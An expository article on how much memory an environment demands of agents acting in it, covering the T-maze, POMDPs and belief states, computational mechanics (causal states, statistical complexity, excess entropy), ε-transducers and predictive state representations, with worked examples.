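# How much memory an environment demands of the agents acting in it

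## Why does an agent need memory, and what exactly is being measured?

In artificial intelligence and control theory, an agent is anything that repeatedly receives an observation and then chooses an action, such as a thermostat or a robot crossing an office building. When the current observation shows everything that bears on the next choice, the agent can react to it without memory. It needs memory when two situations look identical but call for different actions, because only the past can distinguish them. Two bodies of theory bear on how much of the past the agent has to remember: the theory of decisions under partial observation, which comes from control engineering, and computational mechanics, a branch of physics that looks for the smallest models able to predict a process.

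### One bit, carried down a corridor

The usual example is the T-maze, which AI researchers borrowed from neuroscience. Bakker used it in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001) to test whether neural networks could remember information over long gaps in time. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a "road sign" indicates whether the goal lies north or south of the junction at the far end. It then walks through L identical-looking cells to the junction, where it has to turn without being able to see the sign or the goal. In Bakker's version, the correct turn earned 4 points and the wrong turn lost 0.1.

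At the junction the agent sees the same thing whichever way the sign pointed. An agent that uses only its current observation therefore behaves the same way in both cases and is right half the time. To do better, it must arrive at the junction in a different internal state after a "north" sign than after a "south" sign. The two states must stay distinct along the whole corridor, because if they ever merged, the identical observations that follow could not separate them again. So the agent needs to remember only one bit, which way the sign pointed, for L steps.

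Lengthening the corridor increases L, but the agent still has to remember only one bit. The number of bits and the look-back (how many steps into the past the needed information lies) are separate quantities, and a task can require much of one and little of the other. Bakker varied the corridor from 5 to 70 cells. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) went up to 1,500 steps, and the task still required one bit. The same paper also covers simulated robots whose velocities are hidden from the controller. Their look-back is only two steps, since two successive positions give the velocity, but a set of velocities takes many bits to record.

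Ni and colleagues formally defined look-back as memory length. For a policy (a rule for choosing actions), this is the smallest n such that the last n observations and actions determine the policy's choice as well as the longer record does. They acknowledge that memory length doesn't measure how many bits the agent must remember. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, studied that quantity instead. One of their tasks shows the agent several bits, hides them, and after a delay asks for one of them. The agent must remember all the bits until the question arrives and only one from then on, regardless of how long the delay is.

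Delay does make a large difference to training, which is one reason people confuse the two quantities. Having enough memory for a task does not guarantee that an agent will learn to use it. In Bakker's comparison, a table-based learner with one switchable memory bit, exactly what the task requires, did worst. Bakker thought this was probably because it had no direct way to compute how earlier events affected later performance. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that protect stored information, succeeded in every run up to 50 cells. In later experiments by Ni and colleagues, LSTM agents fell below the memoryless score at a look-back of 250, while transformers, which consult a stored window of past inputs, coped with 1,500. A window that long holds 1,500 observations, although the task requires remembering only one bit.

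### Hidden states, histories and beliefs

The standard model of such situations is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six parts:

- a set S of states the world can be in
- a set A of actions
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
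- a reward function R(s, a)
- a set Ω of possible observations
- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′

At each step, the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation and a reward. The agent never sees the state itself, and the part the observation leaves out is called the hidden state. In the T-maze, the hidden state is the side the goal is on and, while the agent is in the corridor, its position.

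An agent can base its actions only on its history, the full sequence of its past observations and actions. This history grows without limit, so a practical agent condenses it into a memory state. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes this with a memory function, which computes the new memory state from the previous one and the latest action and observation. For the T-maze, a very simple memory function is sufficient. It copies the sign when the sign is in view and otherwise leaves the memory unchanged. The Endless T-maze in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) joins corridors in sequence and shows a new cue at the start of each. An agent there may see hundreds of cues, but it needs only one bit of memory at any moment, provided its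 memory function overwrites the old cue.

*Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers also apply the word "memory" to the use of events inside a network's input window, the recovery of events outside that window, and skills that carry over from one task to another. The paper proposes calling memory short-term when the events an agent must recall fall inside its window and long-term when they don't. The same maze can then test short-term memory in one agent and long-term memory in another. Because the label depends on the agent's architecture as well as the task, it can't measure what the task itself demands.

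What would an ideal memory contain? In a POMDP one complete answer is the belief state, the probabilities the agent should assign to the hidden states given its history. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate their theory with a tiger behind one of two closed doors and a reward behind the other. Opening the correct door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door costs 100, and listening costs 1. Listening gives the correct side 85 percent of the time. The general rule for revising a belief b after action a and observation o is Bayes' rule:

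b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum updates the old belief to account for the action's effect on the world, the factor O weights each state by how probable the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the results add up to one. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so here the sum is just the old belief. If the agent starts at 0.5 for each door and hears the tiger on the left, the new probability for "left" is 0.85 × 0.5 divided by (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5), which is 0.85. Opening the right-hand door would then earn 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, so the agent does better to listen again. A second sound from the left raises the belief to about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door would now earn about 6.7 on average. If the second sound had come from the right instead, the belief would have returned to exactly 0.5.

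The belief state is a sufficient statistic, so an agent that has it can throw the history away. Nothing else in the history would improve its knowledge of the present state or raise its expected reward. But the belief state is often far more than the agent needs. After n more sounds from one side than from the other, the odds are (0.85/0.15)ⁿ to 1. This value is different for every n, so an exact record of the belief has no upper limit on its size. Yet the best long-run policy that Kaelbling and colleagues found, for an agent that starts out undecided, is to listen until one side is two sounds ahead and then open the other door, which never requires counting past two.

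### Information in bits

Comparing memory demands across tasks requires a common unit, and information theory supplies one, the bit. *Between order and chaos* (Crutchfield, 2011) explains it in terms of surprise. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so a certain event carries none and the result of a fair coin flip carries one. Entropy is the average surprise over all possible outcomes. It is 1 bit for a fair coin but about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, because the biased coin's usual outcome is not very surprising.

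Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one thing once another is known. Suppose a friend looks at the fair coin and reports the result correctly 85 percent of the time. After the report, the remaining uncertainty about the coin is 0.61 bits. The drop from 1 bit to 0.61 is the mutual information between coin and report, 0.39 bits, and it measures how much either one reveals about the other. Listening once for the tiger is equivalent to hearing this report, since it also gives the correct answer 85 percent of the time.

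Conditional entropy is a natural measure of memory requirements, because an agent does not need to remember what it can currently see. At the start of the T-maze, the sign is in view and the requirement is zero. In the corridor, the uncertainty about the sign given the current observation is one bit, which the agent must supply from memory. After the turn, the requirement is zero again.

Bits can measure either the entropy of an agent's memory or the number of memory states it needs, and the two can differ. If the sign pointed north nine times in ten, its entropy would be 0.47 bits, but an agent that must never turn the wrong way would still need two memory states. The difference arises because entropy depends on how often each state occurs, which a count of states ignores. The two measures agree in the ordinary T-maze because both signs are equally common.

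### Two traditions and four quantities

The control side of the subject, which studies what an agent should do, goes back at least to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Smallwood and Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) showed that with finitely many decisions left, the best achievable payoff is a convex function of the state probabilities, made up of flat pieces, and gave an algorithm for computing it. Its worked example was the upkeep of a machine whose internal condition the controller cannot see. By the time of Monahan's *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (1982), the applications included quality control and internal auditing.

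Computational mechanics studies what an observer can predict. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced its basic ideas in 1989, after chaos theory had shown that even a system obeying exact equations can be predictable only for a limited time. In *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, an interview with Filan, the physicist Paul Riechers says roughly that the guiding rule is to group two pasts together if they lead to the same probabilities for the entire future. These groups are the causal states of the process, and their definition doesn't involve rewards.

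"How much memory does this environment demand?" is therefore at least two questions, and considering an actual agent adds two more. The T-maze separates all four. In this example, the corridor has 64 cells and the agent spends equal time in each.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in mid-corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive demand | The least memory needed to predict the environment's responses, rewards included, as well as the history allows | 7 bits: 6 for the position, 1 for the sign |
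| Control demand | The least memory needed to obtain the best achievable reward | 1 bit |
| Memory use | The memory that a particular policy draws on, whether or not the task requires it | 0 bits for a policy that always turns north, 1 bit for a policy that follows the sign |
| Information a network stores | What the internal state of a trained network contains about the history | Anything up to the network's capacity |

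Predictive demand can exceed control demand because much of what a predictor must track has no effect on which action is best. For example, predicting when the junction will appear requires counting cells, but an agent seeking only the reward can keep walking until it reaches the junction.

Memory use can differ from control demand in either direction, since a policy may ignore something it should remember or depend on something it could safely drop. It can also differ from predictive demand, because predicting an agent and predicting its surroundings are separate problems. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent receives noisy readings of a hidden coin, which one action tosses again and another leaves alone. Predicting the readings for every possible sequence of actions takes infinitely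 many states, while the controller that the paper connects to this environment has three.

The information a network stores can exceed its memory use because some of it may never affect the network's actions. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a robot arm handles an object with one of up to 512 possible masses, and the expert it learns to imitate never uses the mass to choose its actions. During the grasp, reproducing the expert requires no memory, and networks trained only to imitate carried at most 0.10 bits. The team then gave the network an additional store and trained it to identify the mass. The arm succeeded about as often as before, in 90 to 97 percent of trials, so behaviour alone wouldn't have revealed that the network carried another 4.1 to 6.0 bits. More generally, *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that infinitely many internal mechanisms produce any given mapping from what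 an agent perceives to what it does.

A policy can also use information stored in the world rather than in its network. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, trained simple agents to find a goal on a grid, with or without a visible path. Agents with 16 adjustable weights per action collected more reward when they could see the shortest path than agents with 64 weights did when they could not. The experiment measured capacity in weights, which do not convert directly into bits carried from step to step. Li and colleagues warn that a robot's policy may similarly record a cue in the pose of its arm and read it back later, which a measurement of the network's memory alone would miss.

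## How much of the past is needed to predict a process one only watches?

Predictive demand is easiest to define for an observer who has no influence on what happens. The observer sees a sequence of symbols, say 0s and 1s, one at a time, and the history is the symbols seen so far. From this history, the observer must give the right probability for every possible continuation. Keeping the whole history is always enough, so the question is how much of it the observer can discard without predicting any worse.

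### Grouping histories into causal states

Computational mechanics answers with the grouping rule that Riechers described. Two histories h and h′ belong together when

Pr(future | h) = Pr(future | h′), for futures of every length

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, describe how to reach these groups in steps. The first step groups all histories that give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Later steps split any group whose members give different probabilities for the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on. The groups that remain in the limit are the causal states. *Causal blankets* (2020) cautions that when the observer sees only part of a system, causal states, despite their name, are only the states that predict best and need not show what would happen if someone intervened.

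Causal states have a property that makes them usable as a memory: they update themselves. Suppose h and h′ are in the same causal state and the next symbol is s. Write hs for the history h with s added at the end. For any further future f,

Pr(f | hs) = Pr(s followed by f | h) / Pr(s | h)

The right-hand side contains only probabilities of futures given h, and h′ gives the same ones. So hs and h′s also give the same probabilities for the future, which puts them in the same causal state. The observer can therefore work out the next causal state from the current one and the new symbol, without going back to the history. A model with this property is called unifilar. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the ε-machine of the process.

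Statistical complexity is the entropy of the causal states. If the process spends a fraction p(σ) of its time in causal state σ, then

C = −Σ p(σ) log₂ p(σ)

For a fair coin, every history gives the same prediction, so there is one causal state and the statistical complexity C is zero. The sequence 0001 repeated forever has four causal states, one for each position in the pattern, so C is 2 bits. C is higher for the completely predictable pattern than for the completely unpredictable coin because it measures how much the observer has to keep track of, not randomness.

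### Why nothing smaller predicts as well

Like the belief state, the causal state is a sufficient statistic for prediction. This follows from its definition, since all the histories in a causal state give the same probabilities for the future. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that it is also minimal, meaning that one can compute it from any other sufficient statistic.

Minimality is harder to prove. If a rival grouping put histories from two different causal states in one group, an observer who knew only the group would have to predict with a weighted average of two different distributions. That average has higher entropy than the two distributions have on average, so the rival would predict worse than the full history does. Any grouping that predicts as well as the full history must therefore keep each group inside a single causal state, apart from histories that have probability zero.

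So anyone who knows the rival group can work out the causal state. A quantity computed from another cannot have more entropy than the original, so the rival grouping takes at least C bits to store. If it takes exactly C bits, it is the same grouping with different labels. The ε-machine also has the smallest possible number of states, because, as *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization* (2024) notes, it minimises a family of entropies among predictive models, one of which is the logarithm of the number of states.

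Shalizi and Crutchfield say that causal states are optimal for "the hardest job", predicting futures of every length. An observer who only needs to predict the next hundred symbols can merge causal states that differ only after that, which saves memory without making the predictions worse.

Researchers in several fields arrived at much the same construction. Shalizi (2006) lists related ones, including Salmon's "statistical relevance basis" of 1971, Grassberger's "forecasting complexity" of 1986 and the predictive state representations that Littman, Sutton and Singh introduced in 2002.

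### Two processes that need the same number of bits

In the golden mean process, a 1 is followed by 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a 0 is always followed by 1, so no two 0s are adjacent. There are 2 possible sequences of length one, 3 of length two and 5 of length three, and the ratio between successive counts approaches the golden ratio, which gives the process its name.

The last symbol settles the prediction, so there are two causal states, "just saw a 1" and "just saw a 0". A 0 can only follow a 1, and follows it half the time, so the second state is half as common as the first. The probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and

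C = (2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 ≈ 0.918 bits

An observer who kept the last two symbols would predict no better. The pairs 01, 10 and 11 are equally common, so storing the pair would take log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits.

In the even process, 1s come in blocks of even length, so they can be treated as arriving in pairs. When no pair is open, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A 1 opens a pair, and the next symbol must then be another 1 to complete it. The causal states are "no pair open" and "pair open", again with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so C is 0.918 bits. The two processes also have the same entropy rate (the average surprise per symbol for an observer who knows the whole past). It is 0.667 bits, because in both processes a fair choice happens two thirds of the time.

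The look-back is one step for the golden mean process but unlimited for the even process, where the observer needs to know whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even, and the last 0 can be arbitrarily far back. A window of ten symbols contains only 1s about 3 percent of the time. Such a window doesn't help the observer, because the odds that no pair is open are still two to one, as they would be with no window at all. With twenty symbols the failure rate drops to 0.1 percent, but it never reaches zero at any length. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) describes this as the general pattern for processes with unlimited look-back, in which longer windows keep improving the average prediction, with exponentially diminishing returns. An observer with one binary switch, flipped at each 1 and reset at each 0, always knows whether the count is odd or even once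 the first 0 has appeared.

The processes also differ in excess entropy, the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future. The causal state contains all the information the past holds about the future, so excess entropy equals C minus the uncertainty about the current causal state that would remain if the entire future were known. Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield (2009), in *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes*, worked this out for both cases.

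For the even process, the future always reveals the current state, so the excess entropy is the full 0.918 bits. A pair of 1s was open if an odd number of 1s comes before the next 0, and no pair was open if the number is even. For the golden mean process, a 0 as the next symbol shows that the last symbol was a 1. But two thirds of the time the next symbol is a 1, which leaves the two states equally likely. Later symbols don't help, because the process is in the same state after that 1 either way. The remaining uncertainty averages 2/3 × 1 bit, so the excess entropy is 0.918 − 0.667, or about 0.25 bits.

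| | Golden mean process | Even process |
|---|---|---|
| Causal states | 2 | 2 |
| Statistical complexity | 0.918 bits | 0.918 bits |
| Entropy rate | 0.667 bits per symbol | 0.667 bits per symbol |
| Look-back | 1 step | Unlimited |
| Excess entropy | 0.25 bits | 0.918 bits |

No single number captures how much memory prediction needs. The golden mean process and the even process have the same statistical complexity but differ in look-back. The last symbol is enough to predict the golden mean process perfectly, while no finite window is enough for the even process. Which measure matters depends partly on the kind of memory available.

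### Storing more than the past reveals about the future

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that excess entropy can never exceed statistical complexity. The difference between the two is the crypticity of the process, which is 0.667 bits for the golden mean process and zero for the even process. A perfect predictor may have to store information that never shows up in the future, because it must decide what to keep before the future arrives. In the golden mean process, whether the last symbol was a 0 or a 1 changes the prediction of the next symbol, but the next symbol is often a 1 either way. The predictor can't know in advance when the distinction will leave no trace in later symbols.

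Crypticity can account for nearly all the memory. Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, studied a "perturbed coin", which repeats its last symbol with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.49, histories ending in 0 and in 1 lead to slightly different predictions, so there are two equally common causal states and C is one bit. The excess entropy is only about 0.0003 bits. At exactly 0.5, the two states would merge and C would drop to zero.

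So statistical complexity counts every difference in prediction in full, however slight. A high value doesn't show that an observer with less memory would predict much worse. *Information-related complexity* (Perevalov and Grace, 2013) addresses this by treating statistical complexity as one end of a curve, where prediction is perfect. The rest of the curve gives the smaller amounts of information that suffice when one tolerates some loss.

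### Producing a sequence can take less memory than predicting it

Ruebeck and colleagues picture a mouse running from a fox. The mouse has to generate a path and the fox has to predict it, and the two tasks can require different amounts of memory. A predictor's state must be computable from the past symbols, while a generator's state can also depend on random events that the observer never sees.

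For the perturbed coin that repeats itself 49 percent of the time, the construction of Ruebeck and colleagues gives a generator with two states. One is nearly fair and emits a 1 with probability 0.49. The other always emits a 1. After a 1, the generator goes to the nearly fair state. After a 0, it goes there about 96 percent of the time and to the other state about 4 percent of the time. The chance of a 1 following a 0 is then 0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04, or about 0.51, which matches the coin. Since the generator spends 98 percent of its time in the nearly fair state, the entropy of its state is only about 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for the predictor. The fox can't predict from these states, because the path so far doesn't reveal which one the mouse is in.

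In general, the smallest generator needs at least as many bits as the excess entropy and at most as many as the statistical complexity. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017) adds that the generator with the fewest states and the generator with the lowest entropy can be different machines. According to *Ideal stochastic process modeling with post-quantum quasiprobabilistic theories* (2024), there is no systematic method for finding the lowest-entropy generator, and it is known only for selected cases.

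An example from Perevalov and Grace shows why a generator can also need fewer states than any predictor. A hidden source writes the letters A and B at random with equal probability. The observer sees only one symbol for each pair of neighbouring letters: 0 when a B is followed by an A, and 1 for AA, AB and BB. The source needs to store only its last letter to generate the symbols, which takes two states.

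The observer is worse off. When a 0 appears, the latest letter is A. If n 1s then follow, the letters since that A must be zero or more As followed by zero or more Bs, because a B followed by an A would have produced a 0. There are n + 1 such strings, all equally likely, and all but one end in B. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is therefore n / (2(n + 1)), which is 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each n gives a different prediction, so a two-state source produces a process with infinitely many causal states. The statistical complexity is still finite, at 2.71 bits, because long runs of 1s are rare.

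### When statistical complexity is infinite

The trouble arises because the two-state source is not unifilar. From A, the symbol 1 can lead to either A or B, so the observer loses track of the state and can only assign probabilities to the two. These probabilities are the belief state, which the observer updates by Bayes' rule, as in the tiger example. The updated belief depends only on the old belief and the new symbol, so a model built from belief states is always unifilar, but it may need infinitely many of them. The last example had countably many. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) show in *Divergent Predictive States* that sources with only a few hidden states typically lead to uncountably many, often arranged in fractal patterns. The statistical complexity is then infinite.

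An infinite value cannot distinguish one such process from another, so Jurgens and Crutchfield measure how fast the memory grows as the observer records beliefs more precisely. Divide the space of beliefs into cells of width w, and let H(w) be the entropy of the cell that the current belief falls in. Once beliefs that predict alike have been merged, the statistical complexity dimension is

d = limit of H(w) / log₂(1/w) as w goes to zero

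Halving the cell width requires about d more bits. If the source has N hidden states, d is at most N − 1, because N − 1 numbers are enough to specify their probabilities. If there are finitely many causal states, d is zero and the ordinary statistical complexity is more useful.

For many sources with two hidden states, d is the entropy rate divided by the average rate at which a new symbol shrinks the difference between two beliefs. If the entropy rate is one bit per symbol and each symbol shrinks the difference to a third of its size, d is 1 / log₂ 3, or about 0.63. The beliefs then form the Cantor set, the fractal made by repeatedly removing the middle third of every interval.

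That example also shows why the merging matters. Jurgens and Crutchfield use a source whose beliefs form exactly this Cantor set, but every belief gives the next symbol the same 50:50 odds. The process is therefore a fair coin with a single causal state. Predicting it requires no memory, so its true dimension is zero. They consider such cases rare and easy to check for.

A more serious difficulty is overlap, which occurs when different beliefs followed by different symbols lead to the same new belief. The formula then gives only an upper bound on the dimension, which can be far too high. In a family of three-state sources that Jurgens and Crutchfield examine, one setting makes all the symbols independent of the past. The true dimension there is zero, but for part of the family the formula gives 2, the maximum. Almost any small change to the setting brings back uncountably many causal states,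 with a dimension that can be close to 2, although the beliefs occupy only a tiny region. As with the perturbed coin, a large dimension may reflect differences in prediction that hardly matter. The dimension measures how quickly the required memory grows with precision, but not how much the extra precision improves the predictions.

### Estimating the amount from data

All these figures come from processes with known probabilities. Shalizi and Crutchfield first assume that the exact probability of every sequence of every length is known. They also assume discrete symbols, discrete time steps, statistics that don't change over time, and no source of information other than the past. Sometimes the underlying law is known, and one can calculate the ε-machine directly from it. Aguilar (2026), in *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?*, does this for three models of magnetic chains, starting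 from the formulas for their energy.

More often, one has only a recording of the process. Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2002) describe the aim as finding whatever patterns are present rather than recognising patterns already known. A natural procedure is to take all windows up to some length L, count which symbols followed each one, and merge the windows whose counts differ by no more than chance would explain. This works if the process has finitely many causal states, if windows of length L are enough to identify them, and if the recording contains enough examples of each window.

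Windows that are too short can produce a false state, as they do for the even process. With L set to ten, a 0 follows a window of ten 1s one third of the time. That matches neither causal state, since the probability of a 0 is one half when no pair is open and zero when one is. The procedure would produce a third state that only represents uncertainty about which of the two real states is current. Longer windows make the false state rarer, but the number of possible windows can double with each added symbol, which leaves fewer examples of each.

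Too little data causes the opposite error. For the perturbed coin, the procedure has to distinguish a probability of 0.49 from one of 0.51, and that difference reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 10,000 symbols. With 1,000 symbols the procedure would probably merge the two states and report zero bits, and with 100,000 it would almost certainly report one bit. With infinitely many causal states, the estimate may never settle. In the example with the hidden letters, the chance of a 0 is 0.417 after five 1s and 0.429 after six, and the differences keep shrinking with each further 1. Perevalov and Grace point out that distinguishing more causal states takes longer sequences and larger samples, so the number of states found depends on the amount of data.

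Excess entropy is hard to estimate for a different reason, which is that very long sequences contribute to it. Crutchfield (2025), in *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts*, considers a mixture in which a single fair coin flip decides whether the observer will see the golden mean process or the same process with 0s and 1s exchanged. The true excess entropy is 1.252 bits. A calculation from sequences of up to 16 symbols gave 1.223 bits, about 2 percent too low, even though the probabilities were known exactly. For a similar mixture of two even processes, sequences of up to 28 symbols gave a value about 4 percent too low.

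For mixtures like these, a longer recording cannot reveal the full statistical complexity. The golden mean mixture has a statistical complexity of 1.918 bits, with 0.918 for the process itself and one bit for which version is running. But any single recording contains only one version, so analyzing it alone would yield two causal states and 0.918 bits, however long the recording was. The missing bit would appear only after someone restarted the process and happened to get the other version.

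## How is the amount defined when the agent's actions affect what comes next?

An agent's actions affect what it observes, so predicting what happens next requires knowing what the agent will do. If we treat each action and the observation that follows it as a single symbol, the ε-machine of the resulting sequence has to predict the agent as well as the environment. For example, if a robot repeats a routine of 1,000 different steps in a room where its actions have no effect, the ε-machine has 1,000 states that all describe the robot.

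Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, avoid this by taking the future actions as given and predicting only the environment's response. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent when

Pr(future observations | future actions, h) = Pr(future observations | future actions, h′), for every sequence of future actions

The resulting groups are the environment's causal states. These states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the ε-transducer. The robot's room has a single causal state because nothing in the history changes how the room will respond.

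The definition assumes that observations never depend on later actions and that the environment's rules stay the same over time. Under these assumptions, the results for passive observers carry over with nearly the same proofs. The ε-transducer is unifilar, which now means that the current causal state, the latest action and the latest observation together determine the next causal state. No other grouping of histories predicts as well with fewer bits.

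### One hidden bit, with two actions

Suppose an environment contains a hidden bit and offers two actions. "Read" shows the bit and leaves it unchanged, while "flip" reverses it and shows nothing. For an agent that knows the bit's starting value, there are two causal states, "the bit is 0" and "the bit is 1". The memory needed to track them, measured by their entropy, depends on how the agent acts. If the agent chooses actions at random, each state occurs half the time and the entropy is 1 bit. If the bit starts at 0 and the agent never flips it, only one state ever occurs and the entropy is 0 bits.

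Statistical complexity therefore depends on the process X that produces the actions, and is written C(X). Other ways of acting give values between 0 and 1 bit. Suppose the bit starts at 0 and the agent repeatedly chooses, with equal probability, between reading the bit and flipping it twice in a row. Its flips then follow the even process from the previous section. The bit is 0 two thirds of the time, so C(X) is 0.918 bits.

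Barnett and Crutchfield summarize the environment with one number, the channel complexity, which is the supremum of C(X) over all input processes (the smallest value that C(X) never exceeds). It is 1 bit for the hidden bit. It cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of causal states, but it can be lower, because in some environments no input makes those states equally common. One of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples has two causal states but produces the golden mean process whatever the input, so C(X) is always 0.918 bits.

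C(X) depends on how evenly the causal states occur, so it can be high even when the agent rarely has to update its memory. An agent that flips the bit at random, on average once in a million steps, still has a C(X) of 1 bit, because in the long run the bit spends half its time at each value. An agent that flips at every step and never reads also has a C(X) of 1 bit, because the ε-transducer must be able to predict the result of a read at any step. A model that only had to predict what this agent observes would need no memory.

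Channel complexity is not always an upper bound for agents that react to what they see, because Barnett and Crutchfield consider input processes that don't respond to the outputs. Suppose an agent can either toss a coin that lands heads one time in ten and see the result, or look at the coin without tossing it. If the agent fixes its tosses in advance, the coin is heads up a tenth of the time and C(X) is 0.47 bits. But suppose the agent always tosses again after seeing tails, while after seeing heads it tosses one time in nine and looks the other eight times. The coin would then be heads up half the time, and the causal states would have an entropy of 1 bit.

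An agent may also need to remember its past actions along with its observations. In another of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples, the environment alternates between copying its input (the agent's action) and reversing it to produce its output (what the agent observes). If the last input and output matched, the environment was copying and will reverse next, so the agent needs to look back only one step. But an agent that kept only the outputs, or only the inputs, could not work out the current state, however long its record.

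### Describing an environment by its tests

Littman, Sutton and Singh's predictive state representations describe an environment using only actions and observations, rather than hidden states. A test is a possible sequence of future actions and observations, such as "flip, then read and see a 1". Its probability, given a history, is the chance of those observations if the agent takes those actions.

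The system dynamics matrix is a table of these probabilities with a row for every history and a column for every test. It is infinite in both directions. Here is a small part of it for the hidden bit, assuming a fair coin sets the bit's starting value and the agent doesn't see the result.

| History | Read and see 0 | Read and see 1 | Flip, then read and see 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
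| Read and saw 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Read and saw 1, then flipped | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column repeats the first, since reading a 1 after a flip means the bit was 0 before the flip. Every further column is also a weighted sum of the first two. The rank of the matrix is the size of the smallest set of columns whose weighted sums produce all the others, which here is 2. The tests corresponding to the columns in such a set are called core tests.

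A predictive state representation keeps only the current probabilities of the core tests. Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024), in *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*, note that this list of numbers is sufficient to model the system's statistical behaviour, and trace the idea to an earlier method for deterministic systems called diversity-based inference. To update the list after action a and observation o, the agent computes for each core test q

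Pr(q | h, a, o) = Pr(o and then q | h, a) / Pr(o | h, a)

where q's own actions follow a. The numerator and the denominator are both probabilities of tests, so the agent can compute them as weighted sums of the numbers it already has.

Tracking the probabilities of tests can be much simpler than listing the causal states. In the previous section's example with hidden letters, the observer sees a 0 when a B is followed by an A and a 1 otherwise, and there are infinitely many causal states. A passive process like this one is an environment with only one possible action. Let p be the probability that the next symbol is 0. The chance of seeing a 1 and then a 0 is 1/4 whatever the history, because it requires the next two letters to be B and A. So after a 1, p becomes (1/4) / (1 − p), and after a 0, it becomes zero. These two rules give the same predictions as the causal states. The rank is 2,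 for the tests "see 0" and "see 1", but the observer needs to track only p because the two probabilities add up to one.

The rank counts numbers rather than bits, however, and in this example p can take infinitely many values.

### Rank, hidden states and causal states

The number of causal states and the rank of the system dynamics matrix both measure an environment's size. Two histories are in the same causal state exactly when their rows in the matrix are identical, so the number of causal states is the number of different rows. The rank is the number of linearly independent rows, so it can't be larger than the number of causal states.

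Now suppose a model with N hidden states generates the environment. After any history, the agent's belief assigns a weight to each hidden state, and the history's row is the corresponding weighted average of N rows, one for each hidden state. The rank is therefore at most N. The ε-transducer is itself a model that generates the environment, so the smallest such model needs no more states than there are causal states. Putting these together:

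rank ≤ fewest hidden states ≤ number of causal states

The hidden bit with an unknown start shows how the causal states can outnumber the hidden states. The bit has two values, but the agent also needs a causal state for when it doesn't yet know the value. In the table above, the row for that state is the average of the other two, so it adds to the number of distinct rows but not to the number of linearly independent ones.

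The minimum number of hidden states a model needs can also exceed the rank. Suppose an environment shows the agent a card with two random bits and then hides it. The agent may ask for either bit, and then receives the answer and a new card. Everything it can predict depends on the chance that the first bit is 1 and the chance that the second bit is 1. Together with a constant, these give a rank of 3. After the card 11, the answer to either question is certain to be 1, so every hidden state the environment could be in must give that answer to both. Each of the other cards also fixes the answer to either question, and no two cards fix the same pair of answers. No two cards can therefore share a hidden state, so the model needs at least four.

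The rank is low because the agent can ask only one question about each card. If it could ask both, "both bits are 1" would be a test whose probability is not a weighted sum of the others, and the rank would be 4. The gap between the rank and the number of hidden states grows quickly with the number of bits. Ten bits give a rank of 11 but require 1,024 hidden states.

| Environment | Rank | Fewest hidden states | Causal states |
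|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit, start known | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden bit, start unknown | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Hidden letters | 2 | 2 | Infinitely many |
| Two-bit card | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ten-bit card | 11 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The definitions refer to futures of every length, but a model with finitely many hidden states can be checked in finite time. Cakir, Saleemi and Zimmermann show in *On the Theory of Stochastic Automata* (2021) that if two beliefs about the current state of a model with n hidden states give the same probabilities for all tests of up to n − 1 steps, they also agree on longer tests. No shorter limit works in general. In one of their examples, the states form a ring and only one produces an unusual output. Two neighbouring states can then behave identically until step n − 1, so with 100 states it could take 99 steps to tell them apart.

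### Shrinking a simulated world

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) applies these ideas to simulations used to test AI agents before deployment. Detailed simulations take a lot of computation, but a simulation only has to reproduce what the agent could notice, which is the probability of each outcome given the agent's actions.

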